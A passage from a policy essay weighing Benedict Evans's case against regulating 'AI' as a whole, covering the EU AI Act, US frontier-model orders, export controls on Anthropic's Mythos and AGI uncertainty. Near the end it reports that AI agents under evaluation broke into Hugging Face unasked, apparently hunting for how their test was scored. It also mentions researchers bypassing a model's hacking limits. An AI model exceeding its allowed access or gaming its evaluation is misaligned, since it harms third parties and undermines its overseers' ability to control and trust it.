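Evans also objects to the timing, because no one in the industry knows what generative AI will look like in 12 months, whereas social networks look much the same from one year to the next. He writes that nobody will wait 75 years to regulate technology, as happened with seatbelts in cars. But he compares today's legislators to people writing laws about aeroplanes and cars in 1910, and says they should expect much of their work to become irrelevant.

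Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 introduced number plates and driving licences, which identified who was responsible and are still required today. It also set a speed limit of 20 miles an hour, which Parliament abolished for cars in 1930. By that comparison, the AI Act's documentation duties are more likely to last than its threshold of 10^25 operations, although the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

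ChatGPT came out before the Act was finished, 19 months after the Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The proposal already listed credit scoring, student assessment and predictions of reoffending as high-risk, and those uses stayed on the list. But it sorted systems by their intended purpose, and a chatbot that will attempt almost anything doesn't have one, so negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models in a hurry. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill* quotes a later interview in which Gabriele Mazzini, the draft's principal author, complained that alarmism and time pressure don't produce solid laws. The use-based rules proved more durable, which supports Evans's preference for them. The episode also shows their weakness, because a list of uses alone had no proper place for a product that millions of people were about to adopt.

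The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The delay is weak evidence for Evans, because legislators blamed late standards and slow national preparations and didn't argue that AI had outgrown the rules. The Commission also missed the law's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on what counts as high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) dates the drafts to 19 May. Bruegel's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* had predicted that such guidelines and their enforcement would decide whether the Act was ahead of its time or premature, and so far they have gone badly. In December 2026 the high-risk duties for parole and mortgage software still don't apply, while the general-purpose chapter, the part Evans's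 argument supports least, does.

Fast progress may also cause problems for use-based rules. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm imagines a maths teacher in 2028 who builds a weekly quiz that sets each pupil homework at the right level. Grimm made a version in 20 minutes. The Act covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results "steer the learning process", so the teacher could face duties written for software companies. The Commission's draft examples are more lenient towards tools that don't affect grades and might exempt him, but Grimm's point still holds if the quiz counts towards the final mark. Legislators could avoid the problem with a rule about the result, such as a pupil's right to have a teacher re-mark a test, which would apply however the test was first marked.

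After the outcry over Grok in January 2026, legislators also used the Omnibus, which was already before them, to quickly ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The Good Lobby, a campaign group that is otherwise critical of the Omnibus, praised the ban on intimate images as effective regulation because it deals with a concrete and growing harm.

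The ban targets a specific use, as Evans would want, but it applies to makers of general tools as well as makers of undressing apps. A company may not supply a system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The European Parliament and Council of the EU suggest measures such as training the model to refuse and filtering what it produces. The requirement is close to what Evans asked of Grok's maker, and unlike Britain's proposal, it clearly covers general chatbots. The requirements are lighter for developers who release a model openly. The Act exempts purely personal use, so a schoolboy who makes the pictures at home is left to national criminal law.

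## Licensing, the US executive order and the safety summits

In 2023, Sam Altman proposed licensing frontier models, President Biden issued an executive order, and the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park. These responses to frontier models started from the same claim about danger as the EU's systemic-risk duties.

### What became of the 2023 responses

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new federal agency should license AI models above some level of capability and withdraw the licence from any company that broke safety standards. He added that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source developers. Congress never created the agency, and two years later Altman told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

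Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, and Georgetown University's CSET (2023) called it "sweeping". It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. It didn't require them to get permission. Much of the rest of the order directed particular agencies to deal with AI in their own fields, such as hiring, housing and health care, which is close to what Evans recommends. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

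The Bletchley summit opened two days after Biden signed the executive order. According to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, 28 countries signed the summit's main document, a declaration on the promise and risks of AI. The declaration was not binding, but Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the meeting had moved the world forward. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and both still exist under new names without the word "safety". Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi covered a wider range of subjects, and the US and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

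In autumn 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a "new global code" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less keen on a law at home. Breese (2026) reports in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that Narayan said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the data centres to build it and copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal there. Even if he is right about copyright, that rule would stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

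Evans has published little about any of this. One slide in his December 2023 presentation, *AI, and everything else* (Evans, 2023), contains only the words "And a rush to regulate?" His main essays don't discuss Altman's proposal, Biden's order or Bletchley, though he may have said more in his weekly newsletter. He came closest to commenting in June 2026, when he mocked technology figures who had backed Trump because Biden "stood for arbitrary regulation of AI". He was joking about their judgement and didn't say whether he agreed with them about Biden.

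Applying his argument to these three therefore requires inference. Licensing conflicts with it most, because it is a model-based rule that can block a release. The executive order's reporting duty is also model-based, but it is much less burdensome and prohibits nothing. The argument hardly applies to the Bletchley summit, which produced no rules and dealt with a narrower subject than "AI", mainly the dangers of the most capable models.

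### Licensing without a licensing law

Something like Altman's proposal arrived in 2026 anyway. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept it from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. In his newsletter of 12 April, Evans compared Mythos to a single intern who can check everything at once and remember all of it. He said Anthropic had a record of "apocalyptic and somewhat questionable statements", but that security people were taking this one much more seriously.

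The White House then pressured Anthropic over who could use Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that officials had no specific legal power to block a release and no threshold for when to do so. It quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

On 2 June Trump signed an order on frontier models. Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access 30 days before release. The drafters included a clause denying that this was licensing. According to Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, within weeks the government had used the voluntary system to shape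 the release of two of the most powerful models.

That month Anthropic released Fable 5, which the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes as a revised version of Mythos. Days later the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, apparently because researchers at Amazon had bypassed the limits on the models' hacking abilities. The controls also applied to foreign employees inside the United States, and Anthropic took the models down entirely. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The government had lifted the controls on Anthropic by 5 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, called the arrangement "a de facto licensing regime".

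In his newsletter of 14 June 2026, Evans likened the controls to the old export bans on the Power Mac and on strong encryption in web browsers, "attempts that were swept away by history". He also doubted that they could work, because Chinese laboratories were at most a year behind and Anthropic had accused Alibaba of using 29 million fake accounts to copy its models. But he didn't reject every restriction. On 5 July he wrote that the security issues were real but that the process had "no due process or repeatability".

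That last complaint is a better argument for a law than for leaving the companies alone. A statute could set the threshold, name the body that decides and allow an appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. Companies that need to know whether a supplier's model will be available next month would also be better served by a published rule than by a phone call from the White House. Evans hasn't proposed such a statute, but he has accepted that restricting a model can be a reasonable response to a specific danger, which readers might not expect from his comparison with spreadsheets.

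### Why Evans doesn't plan around AGI

Evans objects to rules based on more distant dangers in a May 2024 essay, *Ways to think about AGI*. He separates the fear that an AGI might destroy or control humanity from everyday concerns about face recognition, bias and deepfakes, so he barely discusses the right level of abstraction.

Experts disagree about whether AGI is near, and they admit that they don't know. Surveying them doesn't help, because averaging many uncertain opinions produces a precise number but no knowledge. Evans compares this to bundling sub-prime mortgages into bonds with top credit ratings.

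No one has a theory that could settle the question either. The Apollo engineers knew how far away the moon was and how much thrust their rocket had, so they could use Newton's laws to calculate whether it would get there. Nobody can do this for language models, because nobody knows why they work so well, how much better they can get or how far they have to go. Evans's answer to whether they will get there is "Maybe, yes!"

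He then objects to arguments that make AGI dangerous by definition. If you define AGI as something like a new life form, and assume that more computing power would make it far more intelligent and that it could escape any control, you have assumed the danger you needed to show. We might instead get a general intelligence no cleverer than a dog.

Evans adds that some of the calls for government action come from companies "seeking barriers to competition", though he says plenty of the worry is sincere. He argues that even someone who accepts the worry has to say what governments could do about it, since the research is public, open models are spreading, and suitable chips will be everywhere within a decade or so. As he puts it, "In the end, you can't ban mathematics." He expects by default that AI will become more software and more automation, with its share of pain and scandal, but he presents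 this as the answer he prefers and doesn't claim to have proved it.

Evans has kept to this position since. In a later podcast interview, Farnam Street's *Why AI Isn't What You Think*, he called AI the biggest thing since the iPhone but "only" that, and said that in ten years it would just be software. In a November 2025 slide, he granted that this shift differs from earlier ones because nobody knows how much better the technology could get. He told the audience of his May 2026 presentation to "presume radical uncertainty", and wrote that June that "only an idiot" would think they knew how any of this was going to work.

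Evans has become harsher towards people who fear AGI. In April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, he wrote that everyone outside the "crazy fringes" had concluded that the doomers were "morons". It's hard to see what he had learned about AGI in two years to justify this, since he says we are no closer to knowing the limits of these models.

### What follows from not knowing

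In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, any more than people could foresee the effects of the printing press, and that we should go ahead. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander wrote that if astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching, nobody would be reassured by having no idea what it was going to do.

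Evans mostly avoids the fallacy. He never says that AGI is unlikely because experts disagree, and he warns that the experts' past mistakes don't show that they are wrong now. He also points out that earlier waves of AI turned into ordinary software, and that 200 years of automation have mostly been good for people. This track record should lower anyone's estimate of the danger somewhat. But it comes from machines whose limits people understood reasonably well, and Evans himself says that this has changed.

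Uncertainty can be a reason to act. Suppose someone can't tell whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in ten, and gives the two equal weight. Their overall estimate is about 5%, which is half the higher figure but about fifty times the lower one. Evans could fairly reply that these numbers are invented, and that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is bad enough. He mentions Pascal's Wager, the argument for believing in God because the stakes are infinite. That reply works well against measures that would sacrifice a great deal, such as stopping all training, but much less well against asking a few very rich companies to test what they are building and report on it.

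Evans concedes that the Apollo comparison has a flaw, because nobody thought a failed moon landing could end humanity. He then turns to meteorites, which we know could destroy us, "and yet, we're not really looking for them". But NASA has been looking since the 1990s. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to change its orbit. So governments do spend money watching for a disaster that probably won't come soon. Biden's reporting rule was similarly meant to let the government see what was coming.

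Evans's advice to businesses also applies to legislators. In his column on radical uncertainty, he told entrepreneurs and big companies that they still have to act while everything is changing. In July he described the same problem for regulators, who can either intervene early and guess or wait until everything is clear and be too late. His example was the EU's fine on Google over Android, which took eight years to get through the courts, by which time the argument no longer mattered. Being late about app stores wasted some lawyers' time and left developers paying too much. Someone who takes the dangers of frontier models seriously will want to accept more wrong guesses in regulating them than in regulating app stores.

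### Who gains from the rules

The venture capitalist Bill Gurley raised the same suspicion about motives in a conference talk on regulatory capture in September 2023. Regulatory capture occurs when established companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. Gurley ended by discussing Altman and, according to Fortune (2023), said that the leading AI companies were warning officials about open-source models "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". Gurley invests in challengers, so he had an interest too. Platformer replied during the Bletchley summit that not every safety rule is a case of regulatory capture, and that some of the challengers were also asking governments to step in.

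A company's motive is a reason to check its claims about danger, but it doesn't prove the danger is absent, and Evans doesn't claim that it does. The motive matters more in deciding how to write the rule. A high enough threshold would exempt small companies.

Events in the summer of 2026 complicated the regulatory capture argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more regulation in June, and the government promptly restricted Anthropic's products. Evans enjoyed this, and laughed at safety campaigners who had wanted restrictions and then said "not like that". He also thought the main winners would be open-source models, the rivals that Gurley expected regulation to crush. The episode shows that companies that ask for rules don't always get ones that suit them, but it was a single, improvised case and doesn't show how a permanent licensing agency would behave after ten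 years of lobbying.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, instead accuses the chief executives of misdirection, because they talk about catastrophe as though they were watching a danger that somebody else ought to prevent. Evans makes much the same criticism of Amodei for asking governments to stop companies building things while launching more of them himself. If the charge is fair, it is a reason to put duties on the developers.

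### How long a control has to last

"You can't ban mathematics" is true over decades, the period Evans has in mind, but a control on frontier models might only need to work for a year or two. Finding a flaw in an operating system before criminals do is worth a lot even if everyone has the same tool by next summer, which is why defenders got Mythos first.

For now the strongest models also need data centres that can use as much power as a city, and a government can find those much more easily than it can find mathematics. In his December 2023 slides, Evans estimated that the three big cloud companies were spending perhaps $100 billion on infrastructure that year. By May 2026 he put the four largest spenders' plans for the year at $700 billion, with shortages of chips, memory and electricity.

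The comparison with encryption works better for models that anyone can download, since no export rule can recall them. Copying through fake accounts also weakens controls on models that stay on a company's servers. The time to apply controls is therefore before release, and they will weaken as rivals catch up. Evans's estimate of a year at most is a rough guide to how long that takes. Whether that time is worth the trouble depends on how people use it, and it probably is if they patch software.

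### Dangers that come before a use

Mythos is the clearest case so far of a danger that a list of uses would miss. Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained the model to hack. According to its statement in California Insider, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A regulator who classified models by intended purpose would have treated Mythos as a programming tool, and its other abilities had to be found by testing.

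Breaking into computers is already a crime, and Trump's order refers to the federal laws on computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. But the attackers are often abroad. Evans pointed to the hack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks, which investigators blame on Russia, and asked what would happen if you didn't need to be a country to do that. Whoever at Anthropic decided who could use Mythos was best able to prevent harm from it. Anthropic restricted access without a law requiring it, which shows that a careful company can do so. But if Evans is right that models are commodities, other companies will soon have equally capable models, and they may be less careful.

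The American test for covered models measures one dangerous ability, hacking. Although the rule applies to models, it is specific, and a computer-security expert can judge whether a model meets it. A compute threshold depends on the argument that more computation means more danger. Evans's objection that "AI" is too general has little force against a test for hacking, though it would be stronger against a licence covering every conceivable danger.

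The other incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack Hugging Face and no customer was involved, so a rule on mortgage scoring or parole wouldn't cover the incident.

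Most licensing proposals would not have covered it either, because a licence to release a model does nothing about an accident during testing, and neither does 30 days of government access before release. A closer precedent is a laboratory that handles dangerous germs, which has to follow containment rules even if it never sells anything. A rule on how to run such tests would regulate an activity, so Evans could support it without giving up much of his argument. It would still have to single out developers of very capable models, because ordinary software such as a spreadsheet doesn't need containment rules.

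Existing law may deal with part of this. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Criminal hacking laws fit the case poorly because they generally require intent, and OpenAI didn't mean to break into anything. A claim about careless safeguards fits much better. It also puts the cost on the company that could have prevented the break-in, which is consistent with Evans's reasoning, and it doesn't require Congress to define AI.

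No court has ruled on the claim yet. A judge will have to decide what a careful developer would have done, in a field with few settled practices. Mandatory testing and containment standards would make that decision much easier. Liability also works only if the company can pay. OpenAI can probably pay for the damage to Hugging Face, but no company could pay for an attack that shut down hospitals and power stations across a continent, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to guard against such an attack.
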